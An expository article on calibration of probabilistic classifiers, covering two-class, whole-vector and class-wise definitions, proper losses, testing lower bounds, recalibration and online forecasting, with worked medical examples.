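# Calibration of probabilistic classifiers: whole-vector, class-wise and top-label definitions

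## What it means for a predicted probability to be calibrated

A probabilistic classifier assigns a probability to each class that a case might belong to. For example, it might give an email a 0.7 probability of being spam. The classifier is calibrated when these probabilities match the frequencies with which the classes occur. Weather forecasters, who studied this property first, call it reliability. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) gives the example of a diagnosis system that outputs a cancer probability of 0.1 for 1,000 patients. If the system is calibrated, about 100 of them have cancer, though the exact number varies by chance. If each patient independently had a 10% risk, the count would fall between 81 and 119 about 95% of the time. Chance would be a very unlikely explanation for a count of 200, and a doctor who relied on the 0.1 would be using about half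 the real risk.

Let $X$ be the features of a case, which are the classifier's input (a scan, say, or a list of test results). Let $Y$ be the label, which is the case's true class, and let $K$ be the number of classes. A classifier $f$ turns the features into a probability vector $f(X)$, which has one nonnegative number per class and sums to 1. For three possible diagnoses, the vector might be (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). The predicted class is the one with the highest probability, here the first diagnosis, and that probability, 0.6, is the confidence. The conditional probability $P(A \mid B)$ is the fraction of cases with B that also have A. These fractions depend on the population of cases, so a classifier can be calibrated at one hospital and miscalibrated at another.

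### The two-class definition

With two classes, 1 and 0, a single number describes the whole vector, because the other number is whatever remains of 1. In the two-class setting $f(X)$ therefore means just the probability of class 1, and the classifier is calibrated if

$$P(Y=1 \mid f(X)=q) = q \quad \text{for every } q \text{ that occurs.}$$

Aloud: among all the cases for which the classifier output $q$, a fraction $q$ belong to class 1. At $q = 0.1$ this is the claim about the 1,000 patients. The definition demands the same at every other value the classifier uses, each value separately. (If the outputs vary continuously, no single value has a positive probability of occurring, and the condition becomes $E[Y \mid f(X)] = f(X)$ with probability one. $E$ denotes an average, and the average of a label that is 0 or 1 is just the share of 1s.)

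The left-hand side of the definition makes sense for any classifier, calibrated or not. Vaicenavicius, Widmann and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating model calibration in classification*, call it the calibration function:

$$r(q) = P(Y=1 \mid f(X)=q).$$

The function $r$ maps each predicted probability $q$ to the true frequency of the outcome among the cases that received that prediction. A classifier is calibrated exactly when $r(q) = q$ for every $q$ it predicts.

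Suppose 200 of a hospital's 1,000 patients have a certain disease. A classifier that uses only a scan outputs 0.6 for the 200 patients whose scan is positive and 0.1 for the 800 whose scan is clear. Of the patients with a positive scan, 80 have the disease, as do 120 of those with a clear one, so $r(0.6) = 80/200 = 0.40$ and $r(0.1) = 120/800 = 0.15$. Both predictions are too extreme, the first too high by 0.20 and the second too low by 0.05.

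The calibration error condenses such gaps into one number:

$$\left( E\,\bigl|f(X) - E[Y \mid f(X)]\bigr|^p \right)^{1/p}, \qquad p \ge 1.$$

With $p = 1$, the calibration error is the average gap, $0.2 \times 0.20 + 0.8 \times 0.05 = 0.08$. With $p = 2$, it is $\sqrt{0.2 \times 0.04 + 0.8 \times 0.0025} = 0.10$. As $p$ grows, the largest gap dominates, and the error approaches 0.20. All three values are for the same classifier and the same patients, so a calibration error means little unless one knows the exponent. On real data, $E[Y \mid f(X)]$ is also unknown and has to be estimated.

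The average prediction in this example is $0.2 \times 0.6 + 0.8 \times 0.1 = 0.20$, which equals the share of patients with the disease. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, call this equality global balance. Every calibrated classifier has global balance, but some miscalibrated ones do too, including the one in this example.

### Groups of cases and single cases

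Calibration is a property of groups of cases that share a prediction, and it barely applies to a single case. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, points out that a prediction of 0.7 for a single case is off by 0.3 if the event happens and by 0.7 if it doesn't, so only a correct 0 or 1 could be free of error. If ten cases each have a prediction of 0.7 and seven turn out to be class 1, the predictions are perfectly calibrated. Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021), in *A survey on how to assess and improve predicted class probabilities*, reproduce a similar explanation that the UK Met Office used to give for its rain forecasts: a dry day does not make an 80% forecast wrong, but over a long run of days with that forecast, it should rain on about 80% of them.

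The definition does not imply that 0.7 is the true probability for this particular case. Suppose the hospital also records age, and the 1,000 patients divide as follows.

| Patients with the disease | Positive scan | Clear scan |
|---|---|---|
| Over 60 | 60 of 100 | 60 of 400 |
| 60 or under | 20 of 100 | 60 of 400 |

For a patient over 60 with a positive scan, a classifier that ignores all the features and outputs the overall rate predicts 0.20. One that uses only age predicts 0.24 (120 of 500). One that uses only the scan, with its outputs corrected to the observed rates, predicts 0.40, and one that uses both predicts 0.60. All four classifiers are calibrated, but their predictions for the same patient range from 0.20 to 0.60. Adding a blood test might change the prediction again. Dawid, in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), counted it as an advantage of calibration that it doesn't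 require settling the "true" probability of rain on a given day. Defining that probability would require picking out the days that were alike in all relevant respects, and Dawid doubted that forecasters would agree on which days those were.

The standard warning in this literature is about the classifier that always outputs the overall rate, or base rate. If half the images in a collection show dogs and half show cats, a model that outputs 0.5 for every image is calibrated, as Kumar and colleagues note, but it is useless for telling dogs from cats.

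The four hospital classifiers are examples of a general result that Vaicenavicius and colleagues state as a proposition. If a classifier sorts cases into groups using only their features, in any way, and outputs for each case the class frequencies of its group, then it is calibrated. This holds for any number of classes.

The proof is short. Pick any output $q$. The cases that receive it make up one whole group, or several whole groups that happen to share the same frequencies (the two clear-scan groups in the table do, at 0.15). Within each of those groups the classes occur with frequencies $q$, so they also occur with frequencies $q$ when one pools the groups. In symbols, let $h(X)$ be the group, and let $g_k(X) = P(Y=k \mid h(X))$ be the output for class $k$. Since $g(X)$ depends on $X$ only through $h(X)$, averaging in two stages gives

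$$P(Y=k \mid g(X)) = E\bigl[P(Y=k \mid h(X)) \mid g(X)\bigr] = E[g_k(X) \mid g(X)] = g_k(X).$$

If every distinct $X$ is its own group, $g$ is the ideal classifier $P(Y \mid X)$. If there is only one group, $g$ is the constant base-rate forecast. There are typically infinitely many calibrated classifiers between these extremes. Vaicenavicius and colleagues find this encouraging because the ideal classifier is almost impossible to find, but a calibrated one may be within reach. With so many calibrated classifiers, calibration alone is also weak evidence of quality. The proposition assumes that each group's frequencies are known exactly, but in practice they are estimated, and the estimates are poor for small groups.

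### Proper losses

A proper loss is the usual tool for separating useful calibrated classifiers from useless ones. It is a penalty, computed from the forecast and the outcome, whose expected value is lowest when the forecaster reports the true probabilities. The loss is strictly proper if only the true probabilities reach that minimum. The two most common examples, log-loss and the Brier score, are both strictly proper. Log-loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the class that occurred. The Brier score is the sum over the classes of the squared difference between forecast and outcome, where the outcome is 1 for the class that occurred and 0 for the others. With two classes, many people halve the Brier score and write it as $(f(X) - Y)^2$, the form used below.

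Plenty of reasonable-looking penalties are improper. Take the absolute difference $|f(X) - Y|$ and an event whose true probability is 0.3. An honest forecast of 0.3 has an expected penalty of $0.3 \times 0.7 + 0.7 \times 0.3 = 0.42$, while a forecast of 0 has an expected penalty of only 0.3, so the penalty rewards false certainty. For the squared difference, a forecast $p$ of an event with true probability $q$ has the expected penalty

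$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q),$$

which is smallest at $p = q$ and nowhere else.

The same identity splits the loss of a whole classifier. Among the cases that share a prediction, the true frequency is $r(f(X))$. Put that in place of $q$, average over all cases, and the result is

$$E[(f(X)-Y)^2] = E[(f(X)-r(f(X)))^2] + E[r(f(X))(1-r(f(X)))].$$

The term with the squared gap is the calibration part, which equals the square of the calibration error with $p = 2$. The other term, often called refinement loss, depends only on how the classifier groups the cases. It is small when the groups are nearly pure, with frequencies close to 0 or 1, so more informative groupings have lower refinement loss. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, proved a corresponding split for every strictly proper loss and any finite number of classes. In that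 version, refinement loss is the uncertainty of the base rate minus a "resolution" term, which measures how far the group frequencies spread around the base rate.

Here are the hospital's classifiers, with the original scan classifier (0.6 and 0.1) next to its corrected version (0.40 and 0.15).

| Classifier | Calibration part | Refinement loss | Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 0.20 | 0 | 0.160 | 0.160 |
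| Age only | 0 | 0.158 | 0.158 |
| Scan only, original | 0.010 | 0.150 | 0.160 |
| Scan only, corrected | 0 | 0.150 | 0.150 |
| Scan and age | 0 | 0.142 | 0.142 |

The original scan classifier does no better than the constant prediction because its miscalibration cancels the benefit of the information in the scan. The Brier loss alone does not show this, because it combines both effects in one number. A lower loss therefore does not prove better calibration, because a badly calibrated but informative classifier can have a lower loss than a calibrated but less informative one.

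Charpentier and Fernandes Machado further divide the refinement loss into the loss from information lost when the classifier compresses the features into its output, and the loss from what cannot be predicted from those features. For the original scan classifier, the full decomposition is $0.160 = 0.010 + 0.008 + 0.142$. Recalibration, which adjusts the outputs of a finished classifier, can remove the 0.010. Removing the 0.008 requires a classifier that also uses age, and the 0.142 remains until the hospital measures something new.

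### From rain forecasts to neural networks

Meteorologists were comparing forecast probabilities with outcomes a century ago. Silva Filho and colleagues reprint a table of 123 rain forecasts that Cleve Hallenbeck published in 1920. It rained after 8 of the 15 forecasts between 40 and 49 percent, a rate of 53 percent. Hallenbeck's forecasts were mostly a little too low.

Forecasters who knew how their office would grade them could hedge, forecasting whatever scored well instead of what they expected. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Glenn Brier (1950) proposed the squared-difference score that now bears his name because forecasters cannot beat it by hedging. He also compared 85 rain forecasts with the observed frequencies and found the forecasts much too high. When the forecast was 0.80 or more, it rained only half the time. Brier warned that a good match between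 forecast and observed frequencies would not show how useful the forecasts were, since one also has to know how often the forecaster gave probabilities near 0 or 1.

Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler found in 1977 that experienced weather forecasters were, on the whole, well calibrated, and practice seems to have helped. Dawid, who cites that result, proved that a forecaster whose probabilities obey the laws of probability, and who updates them daily as outcomes come in, must be certain of being well calibrated in the long run, however bad the record so far. Dawid regarded this as a problem for the theory of rational belief, since no realistic forecaster should be so sure.

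Machine learning took up the subject seriously much later. In 2005, Alexandru Niculescu-Mizil and Rich Caruana found that neural networks typically produced well-calibrated probabilities on two-class tasks. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) found in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that this was no longer true. They compared LeNet, an old 5-layer design, with a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. The ResNet was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy. Its estimated calibration error, measured on confidence alone, was 16.53%, compared with 4.85% for LeNet.

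Some newer deep networks are underconfident, so the common claim that deep networks are overconfident no longer holds in general. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, tested newer image networks on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and found them underconfident on images of the kind they had trained on. One of them, ConvNeXt, was right 86.2% of the time but had an estimated calibration error of 0.094, compared with 0.038 for an older Vision Transformer that was right 81.8% of the time. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) asked 15 leading language models to state their confidence in their answers, and found that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated and that newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones.

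Each CIFAR-100 network output a hundred probabilities per photograph, but Guo and colleagues checked only one, the confidence. With two classes, the probability of class 1 determines the whole vector, but with three or more it does not. For the earlier vector (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), one could collect the cases that received exactly this vector, all the cases that received 0.3 for the second class, whatever the other two numbers were, or all the cases with a confidence of 0.6, whatever the predicted class. A classifier can match the frequencies in some of these sets and be far off in others. So anyone who calls a classifier with three or more classes calibrated has to specify which of the output numbers the frequencies are conditioned on.

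## Calibration of the whole probability vector

The strictest definition conditions on all the output numbers at once. A classifier has whole-vector calibration if, among the cases that receive the vector $q = (q_1, \dots, q_K)$, the classes occur with the frequencies listed in $q$:

$$P(Y=i \mid f(X)=q) = q_i \quad \text{for every class } i \text{ and every vector } q \text{ that occurs.}$$

If 1,000 patients receive the vector (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), about 600 should have the first diagnosis, 300 the second and 100 the third. If the counts are instead 600, 100 and 300, the confidence of 0.6 is correct for these patients, but the classifier does not meet the definition because the other two probabilities are swapped. This cannot happen with two classes, where the condition reduces to the two-class definition.

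A shorter form uses one-hot vectors. These code the label as $K$ numbers, with a 1 in the position of the true class and 0 everywhere else, so that the second of three diagnoses becomes (0, 1, 0). The average of many one-hot vectors is the list of class frequencies, so the definition becomes

$$E[Y \mid f(X)] = f(X).$$

The literature has many names for this condition. Popordanoska, Sayer and Blaschko (2022) call it canonical calibration in *A Consistent and Differentiable Lp Canonical Calibration Error Estimator*, and Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021) call it distribution calibration in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*. Widmann, Lindsten and Zachariah (2019) call it strong calibration in *Calibration tests in multi-class classification*, and Silva Filho and colleagues call it multiclass calibration. Lane also lists "joint" and "full". The most confusing name is "perfect calibration",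 because Guo and colleagues used it for a much weaker condition on the confidence alone, as Vaicenavicius and colleagues point out.

The strict definition is appealing because it lets any decision-maker, with any losses, calculate the expected loss of a decision rule from the predictions, as Zhao and colleagues proved.

### The calibration function and the choice of distance

The calibration function now takes a vector and returns a vector:

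$$r(q) = E[Y \mid f(X)=q] = \bigl(P(Y=1 \mid f(X)=q), \dots, P(Y=K \mid f(X)=q)\bigr).$$

For the patients above, $r(0.6, 0.3, 0.1) = (0.6, 0.1, 0.3)$. As with two classes, calibration means that $r(q) = q$ for every output $q$. The calibration error is again the average distance between $r(f(X))$ and $f(X)$, but with vectors one first has to choose a distance.

The L1 distance adds up the absolute differences, which gives $0 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4$ for these patients. Total variation is half of that, 0.2, and equals the largest error in the probability of any set of classes. The L2, or Euclidean, distance is the square root of the sum of squared differences, here $\sqrt{0.08} \approx 0.28$, though some authors leave out the root, which would give 0.08. With two classes, total variation is the absolute difference between the predicted probability and the frequency of either class, and L1 is twice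 that.

The choice can change which of two classifiers looks better. Suppose one classifier is off by 0.2 on two of ten classes, while another is off by 0.05 on all ten.

| Errors in the ten probabilities | L1 | Total variation | L2 | Squared L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 on two classes | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.080 |
| 0.05 on all ten | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.025 |

The second classifier is worse in L1 and better in L2. This difference between the two measures can grow with the number of classes. For example, a classifier might give each of 1,000 classes a probability of 0.001 when only 500 of them ever occur, each with frequency 0.002. Its L1 error is 1.0, half of the largest possible value, but its L2 error is only about 0.03. A small L2 error is therefore weak evidence of whole-vector calibration when there are many classes.

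Popordanoska and colleagues use a family that covers both distances:

$$\left(E\,\|r(f(X)) - f(X)\|_p^p\right)^{1/p}, \qquad \|x\|_p^p = \sum_{i=1}^K |x_i|^p.$$

Setting $p=1$ gives the average L1 distance, and $p=2$ gives the root of the average squared L2 distance. Vaicenavicius and colleagues also allow averaging over only one region of vectors, for a user who cares about some predictions more than others, and mention the worst gap as an alternative to the average.

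### Counting the vectors

Estimating $r(q)$ directly requires many cases that received $q$. A neural network rarely outputs exactly the same vector for two cases, so one has to round its outputs. Rounding each vector to multiples of 0.1 that still sum to 1 leaves $\binom{K+9}{10}$ possible vectors, one for each way to divide ten tenths among $K$ classes.

| Classes | Possible rounded vectors | Cases per vector in a test set of 10,000 |
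|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11 | 909 |
| 3 | 66 | 152 |
| 10 | 92,378 | 0.11 |
| 100 | about $4 \times 10^{13}$ | about $2 \times 10^{-10}$ |

With three classes, the average vector has enough cases for a rough estimate of its class frequencies. With ten classes, most possible vectors never appear. With a hundred classes and evenly spread predictions, the chance that any two of the 10,000 cases share a vector is about one in a million. A vector that appears once has only one observed label, which is almost no evidence about the frequencies of all the classes.

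Steps of 0.1 are also far too coarse for a hundred classes, since they cannot represent a vector in which every class has probability 0.01. To keep the total rounding error below 0.1 across all hundred classes, one needs steps of about 0.001, and then there are about $10^{143}$ vectors. (With a fixed step, the count grows only as a power of $K$. It becomes exponential in $K$ when the step has to shrink as classes are added, which is what accuracy in L1 requires.)

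Popordanoska and colleagues note that real predictions tend to gather near the edges of the space of vectors, where most classes have a probability close to zero. This helps somewhat, since thousands of easy photographs may share the rounded vector that gives one class a probability of one, but the doubtful ones scatter over vectors that each appear only once. Gupta and Ramdas (2021) warn in *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions* that bins fixed in advance can fill very unevenly, and that estimates are poor in bins with few cases. Smoothing over neighbouring vectors instead of binning has a similar problem. According to Huang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *h-calibration*, the bias of such estimates grows with the number of classes, and offsetting it takes exponentially more data.

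The difficulty of checking calibration depends on how many different vectors the classifier outputs, and a large $K$ only allows more of them. According to Zhao and colleagues, the amount of data needed to certify a classifier is proportional to the number of different vectors. A classifier that outputs the same vector for every input is easy to check even with 1,000 classes.

### A lower bound for testing

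Gopalan, Hu and Rothblum (2024), in *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration*, proved that any test requires exponential resources in general, even if it doesn't rely on repeated vectors. The counts show only that the obvious method fails.

Their test sees $n$ independent pairs of a predicted vector and a label. It must accept any perfectly calibrated classifier with probability at least 2/3, and reject with the same probability any classifier whose distance from calibration is at least $\alpha$. That distance is the smallest average L1 change to the predictions that would make them perfectly calibrated. Once $K$ is large enough, every such test needs

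$$n \ge \left(\frac{c}{\alpha}\right)^{(K-1)/2}$$

cases, where $c$ is a positive constant.

This distance can be much smaller than the calibration error. Suppose it rains on half of all days, and a forecaster says 0.51 before every wet day and 0.49 before every dry one. The gap between forecast and frequency is 0.49 every time, but moving each forecast by 0.01, to 0.5, makes the forecaster calibrated. The distance never exceeds the L1 calibration error, because replacing every vector $q$ by $r(q)$ produces a calibrated classifier. So the lower bound also applies to a test that must reject every classifier with an L1 calibration error of at least $\alpha$.

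The proof starts from a set of vectors that are separated by some minimum L1 distance and are each at least 1/3 away from every forecast that gives one class a probability of 1. Such a set can be exponentially large in $K$. The next step uses two classifiers that both draw their predictions uniformly from this set.

The first classifier is perfectly calibrated because each case gets a fresh label, drawn with the probabilities in its predicted vector. For the second, the label is drawn the same way the first time a vector comes up, but every later case with that vector gets the same label. The true frequencies for each vector are then 1 for one class and 0 for the rest, so every prediction is off by at least 1/3 in L1. Small changes to the predictions cannot correct this. Merging 0.49 and 0.51 let their errors cancel, but these vectors are too far apart to merge with small changes.

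Until a vector repeats, each label is the first drawn for its vector, so the two classifiers produce data with exactly the same distribution and no test can tell them apart. As in the birthday problem, the first repeat among $N$ equally likely vectors takes on the order of $\sqrt{N}$ draws, which is why the exponent in the bound is $(K-1)/2$ and not $K-1$. With $4 \times 10^{13}$ vectors, the first repeat comes after about 8 million draws on average.

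The theorem does not specify $c$ or the smallest sufficient $K$, so it does not give a sample size for a particular ten-class problem. It is also a worst-case result, so a modest test set can still reveal many miscalibrated classifiers, such as one that predicts a class far more often than the class occurs. But passing such a check does not show that the whole vector is calibrated, because the second classifier in the proof would probably pass too.

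### Recalibrating under a different error

Repairing a classifier's calibration, unlike testing it, requires a second goal, because a constant forecast of the base rates is already calibrated. Gopalan and colleagues rule out this repair by requiring that recalibration not increase the squared loss, which is the Brier score of the whole vector.

Bairaktari and Nguyen (2025), in *Sample-efficient Multiclass Calibration under ℓp Error*, found a method that meets nearly this requirement without exponentially many samples, for a different measure of error. They round the vectors down to a grid and treat each rounded vector as a bin. Let $m_v$ be the share of all cases that fall in bin $v$, and let $g_{v,j}$ be the gap between the average prediction for class $j$ and its frequency in that bin. Their error is

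$$\mathrm{Err}_p = \Bigl(\sum_v \sum_{j=1}^K (m_v\, g_{v,j})^p\Bigr)^{1/p}.$$

With $p=1$ this is the average L1 gap across bins. As $p$ goes to infinity, it becomes the largest single product $m_v\,g_{v,j}$. For every $p$ above 1, the method takes any classifier and brings this error down to $\varepsilon$, while the squared loss rises by at most a small amount. The number of samples is, up to logarithmic factors,

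$$\left(\frac{2^{1/(p-1)}}{\varepsilon^{p/(p-1)}}\right)^2,$$

and the number of classes enters only through a logarithm. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the formula gives 100 when $p$ is infinite, 40,000 when $p=2$, and about $10^{28}$ when $p=1.1$. At $p=1$ it breaks down, and the method offers no guarantee.

The reason is that small bins stop mattering once $p$ exceeds 1. If no bin holds more than a share $\beta$ of the cases, then

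$$\sum_v \sum_j (m_v\, g_{v,j})^p \le \beta^{p-1} \sum_v \sum_j m_v\, g_{v,j} \le 2\beta^{p-1},$$

since the L1 gap in a bin is at most 2. For $p>1$ the right-hand side vanishes as $\beta$ shrinks, however wrong the predictions are. So the algorithm corrects only the bins that hold a substantial share of cases, of which there cannot be many, and elsewhere leaves the predictions as they were, apart from rounding.

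Suppose the second classifier from the lower-bound proof has $4 \times 10^{13}$ equally likely vectors, each in its own bin. Every prediction is badly wrong, and at $p=1$ the error is at least 1/3. At $p=2$ the error is at most $\sqrt{2/N}$, about $2 \times 10^{-7}$, so the classifier already counts as almost perfectly calibrated and needs no repair. The measure of Popordanoska and colleagues, also with $p=2$, would still be at least 1/6, because it does not raise the share of cases to the power $p$. Two papers can therefore both report an error "with $p=2$" but use very different measures.

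Bairaktari and Nguyen chose their measure so that a sample of reasonable size can detect any error it counts. This is a sensible trade-off for a classifier whose predictions concentrate on a few hundred vectors, but a low value gives very little information about whole-vector calibration if the classifier almost never repeats a vector.

### Forecasting online

In online forecasting, the forecaster announces a probability vector over $K$ outcomes each day and then sees which outcome occurred. After $T$ days, one groups the days by announced vector and compares each vector with the outcome frequencies in its group. The forecaster is $\varepsilon$-calibrated if the L1 distance between the two, averaged over days, is at most $\varepsilon$. This guarantee has to hold even if an adversary picks the outcomes after studying the past forecasts. The forecaster must therefore randomise. If the outcomes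 were rain and no rain, for example, an adversary who could predict the forecast could make it rain exactly when the stated chance of rain was below one half.

Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed in the 1990s that such forecasting is possible, but their method needs about $(1/\varepsilon)^K$ days. Some researchers believed the exponential dependence on $K$ was unavoidable. Peng (2025), in *High dimensional online calibration in polynomial time*, gave a strategy that needs only $K^{O(1/\varepsilon^2)}$ days, ignoring logarithmic factors in the exponent, which is polynomial in $K$ for any fixed $\varepsilon$.

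The strategy keeps about $\log(K)/\varepsilon^2$ sub-forecasters and picks one at random each day. Each sub-forecaster uses the outcome frequencies over a recent stretch of days as its forecast, and the stretches have very different lengths. A sub-forecaster does badly only if the frequencies shift within its stretch. When they do, the shorter periods inside the stretch have lower entropy (a measure of unpredictability), on average, than the stretch as a whole. Entropy starts at no more than $\log K$ and cannot fall below zero, so large shifts cannot occur at every time scale. Averaged over all the sub-forecasters, the error is about $\varepsilon$.

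Fishelson, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *High-Dimensional Calibration from Swap Regret*, obtained the same rate with a nearly identical algorithm and extended the analysis to other distances. For forecasts in a Euclidean ball, with error measured in L2, the number of days required does not depend on the dimension. Fishelson and Mohri (October 2026), in *High-Dimensional Online Calibration from Harmonic Weights*, reduced the L1 requirement to $K^{O(1/\varepsilon)}$ days. Their forecaster averages past outcomes with weights proportional to 1, 1/3, 1/5 and so on, from newest to oldest, then picks among its stored averages with weights of the same form.

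For 1,000 outcomes and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, with all hidden constants set to 1, the three rates give $10^{1000}$, $10^{300}$ and $10^{30}$ days. Even the smallest figure is far longer than any real record of forecasts. Further improvement is limited, because Fishelson, Golowich and colleagues proved that, when $K$ is large enough, the number of days must grow exponentially in some power of $1/\varepsilon$.

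This is consistent with the lower bound for testing, because an online forecaster chooses which vectors to announce and can reuse them, whereas a tester has to take whatever vectors the classifier produces. Peng's forecaster also uses only past outcomes, not features, so it cannot be used to check whether an existing image classifier is calibrated, or to repair it while keeping what it has learned about images. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) notes that online calibration is strictly harder than building a calibrated predictor from independent samples, which takes about $1/\varepsilon^2$ samples when the guarantee covers the population as a whole and not separate subgroups.

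## Class-wise calibration

Whole-vector calibration is hard to check because so few cases share a vector. Class-wise calibration avoids the problem by conditioning on one entry of the vector at a time. Let $f_l(X)$ be the probability that the classifier gives to class $l$. The classifier has class-wise calibration if

$$P(Y=l \mid f_l(X)=q) = q \quad \text{for every class } l \text{ and every value } q \text{ that occurs.}$$

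A classifier is class-wise calibrated if, for every class $l$ and probability $q$, a fraction $q$ of the cases where it gave class $l$ a probability of $q$ belong to that class, regardless of the probabilities it gave the other classes.

Class-wise calibration means that $K$ two-class classifiers are all calibrated, one for each class against the rest. For class $l$, the classifier is $f_l$, and each case is labeled 1 if it belongs to $l$ and 0 if it doesn't.

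Checking class-wise calibration takes far less data than checking whole-vector calibration. Rounding predictions to tenths gives each entry 11 possible values, so ten classes require 110 observed frequencies instead of 92,378. Every test case also counts towards the estimates for every class. High probabilities for uncommon classes are still hard to check. With 100 equally common classes and 10,000 test cases, calibrated predictions for any one class average 0.01, so at most about 200 cases can have a predicted probability of 0.5 or more for that class.

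### Which cases each claim pools

Suppose a classifier gives each of 300 patients probabilities for bronchitis, pneumonia and embolism (a blood clot in the lung), in that order. It outputs only three different vectors, each for 100 patients.

| Predicted vector | Bronchitis | Pneumonia | Embolism |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) | 70 | 20 | 10 |
| (0.5, 0.2, 0.3) | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| (0.3, 0.4, 0.3) | 30 | 60 | 10 |

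Class-wise calibration makes six claims about these patients, one for each probability that each disease receives.

| Claim | Vectors pooled | Patients with the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Bronchitis, 0.5 | (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.2, 0.3) | 100 of 200 |
| Bronchitis, 0.3 | (0.3, 0.4, 0.3) | 30 of 100 |
| Pneumonia, 0.4 | (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) and (0.3, 0.4, 0.3) | 80 of 200 |
| Pneumonia, 0.2 | (0.5, 0.2, 0.3) | 20 of 100 |
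| Embolism, 0.3 | (0.5, 0.2, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.4, 0.3) | 60 of 200 |
| Embolism, 0.1 | (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) | 10 of 100 |

All six claims are true, so the classifier is class-wise calibrated. Bronchitis is the predicted class for half of the patients given a 0.4 probability of pneumonia. Embolism is never the predicted class, but the definition still applies to both of the probabilities the classifier assigns to it.

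None of the three vectors matches the class frequencies among the patients who received it. The vectors (0.5, 0.2, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.4, 0.3) both give embolism a probability of 0.3, but half of the patients with the first vector have an embolism and a tenth of those with the second do. The prediction of 0.3 is correct for the two groups combined because the errors cancel.

### History of the definition

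*Beyond temperature scaling* (Kull, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2019) credits the definition to Bianca Zadrozny and Charles Elkan, who in 2002 were looking for a way to calibrate classifiers with many classes. Methods for calibrating two-class classifiers already existed. Zadrozny and Elkan proposed splitting the problem into two-class problems, calibrating each one, and combining the results.

The idea became a standard way to judge classifiers, as well as to repair them, around 2019, when several groups described it under different names. Kull and colleagues called such a classifier "classwise-calibrated", while Vaicenavicius and colleagues wrote of calibrated marginal predictions. (A marginal distribution is the distribution of one quantity when the others are averaged out.) In *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning*, Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues (2019) proposed computing a binned error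 for each class and averaging over the classes. They wrote that, with unlimited data and bins, their measure is zero only if the model is calibrated. This is correct under their class-wise definition of calibration, but the measure would also be zero for the classifier above, whose vectors are all wrong.

Nixon and colleagues argued for looking at every class because a physician may care a great deal about the second or third most likely disease. Looking at each class separately can also reveal errors that cancel when the classes are pooled. Kull and colleagues found such errors in a network for CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs in ten classes, after recalibrating it with temperature scaling, which divides all the raw scores by a single number. A test at the 1% level did not reject the hypothesis that the network's confidence was calibrated ($p = 0.017$), but the corresponding test clearly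 rejected class-wise calibration ($p < 0.0001$). The probabilities for two of the classes were systematically wrong in opposite directions, and temperature scaling cannot treat two classes differently.

### The marginal calibration error

Kumar and colleagues turned the definition into an error with a weight for each class:

$$\left( \sum_{k=1}^K w_k\, E\Bigl[\bigl(f_k(X) - P(Y=k \mid f_k(X))\bigr)^2\Bigr] \right)^{1/2}.$$

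They call it the marginal calibration error. The expectation is the squared two-class calibration error (with $p=2$) for class $k$ against the rest, and $w_k$, a number between 0 and 1, is the importance of calibrating that class. If all classes matter equally, $w_k = 1/K$. (The paper misprints this as $1/k$.) They abbreviate the error to MCE, which stands for maximum calibration error in other papers, including *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions*.

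Some later papers drop the weights. *Diagnostic Uncertainty Calibration* (2020) cites Kumar and colleagues for its class-wise error but adds up the squared errors of the classes before taking the root. The result is $\sqrt{K}$ times what equal weights would give, or about 3.2 times with ten classes and 10 times with a hundred. *Bandwidth Selection in Kernel Density Estimation for Model Calibration* (2026) also uses a sum. Class-wise ECE, the binned version with absolute differences, has a similar problem of scale.

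### When equal weights are wrong

Weighting the classes equally is a poor choice when one class is a rare and dangerous disease. Suppose 2% of a clinic's patients have the disease, and each of two classifiers gives every patient the same vector.

| | Condition A | Condition B | Rare disease | Error with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True frequency | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.02 | |
| First classifier | 0.55 | 0.448 | 0.002 | 0.036 |
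| Second classifier | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.02 | 0.057 |

The first classifier has the lower error even though it understates the risk of the dangerous disease by a factor of ten. The second gets that risk exactly right but makes larger errors on the two common conditions.

Giving the disease moderately more weight doesn't change the ranking. If the two common conditions share the remaining weight equally, the disease needs about 91% of the total before the second classifier ranks higher. The weight has to offset the small size of the disease's errors as well as reflect its importance. A tenfold underestimate of a 2% risk is an absolute error of only 0.018, and squaring makes it even smaller.

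Another option is to weight each error by one divided by the predicted probability. *Measuring multi-calibration* (2025) describes this "proportional" calibration, an idea of La Cava and colleagues (2023). The first classifier's error on the rare disease then becomes $0.018/0.002 = 9$, compared with $0.05/0.55 \approx 0.09$ on condition A. This weighting penalizes underestimates more heavily than overestimates. A prediction of 0.02 for a true risk of 0.002 would have a relative error of only 0.9.

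*Metrics reloaded* (2022), a set of recommendations for evaluating medical image analysis, advises using class-wise error when some classes matter more than others. It recommends reporting the error both for each class and as an average weighted by importance. The per-class figures are useful because readers may disagree about the weights.

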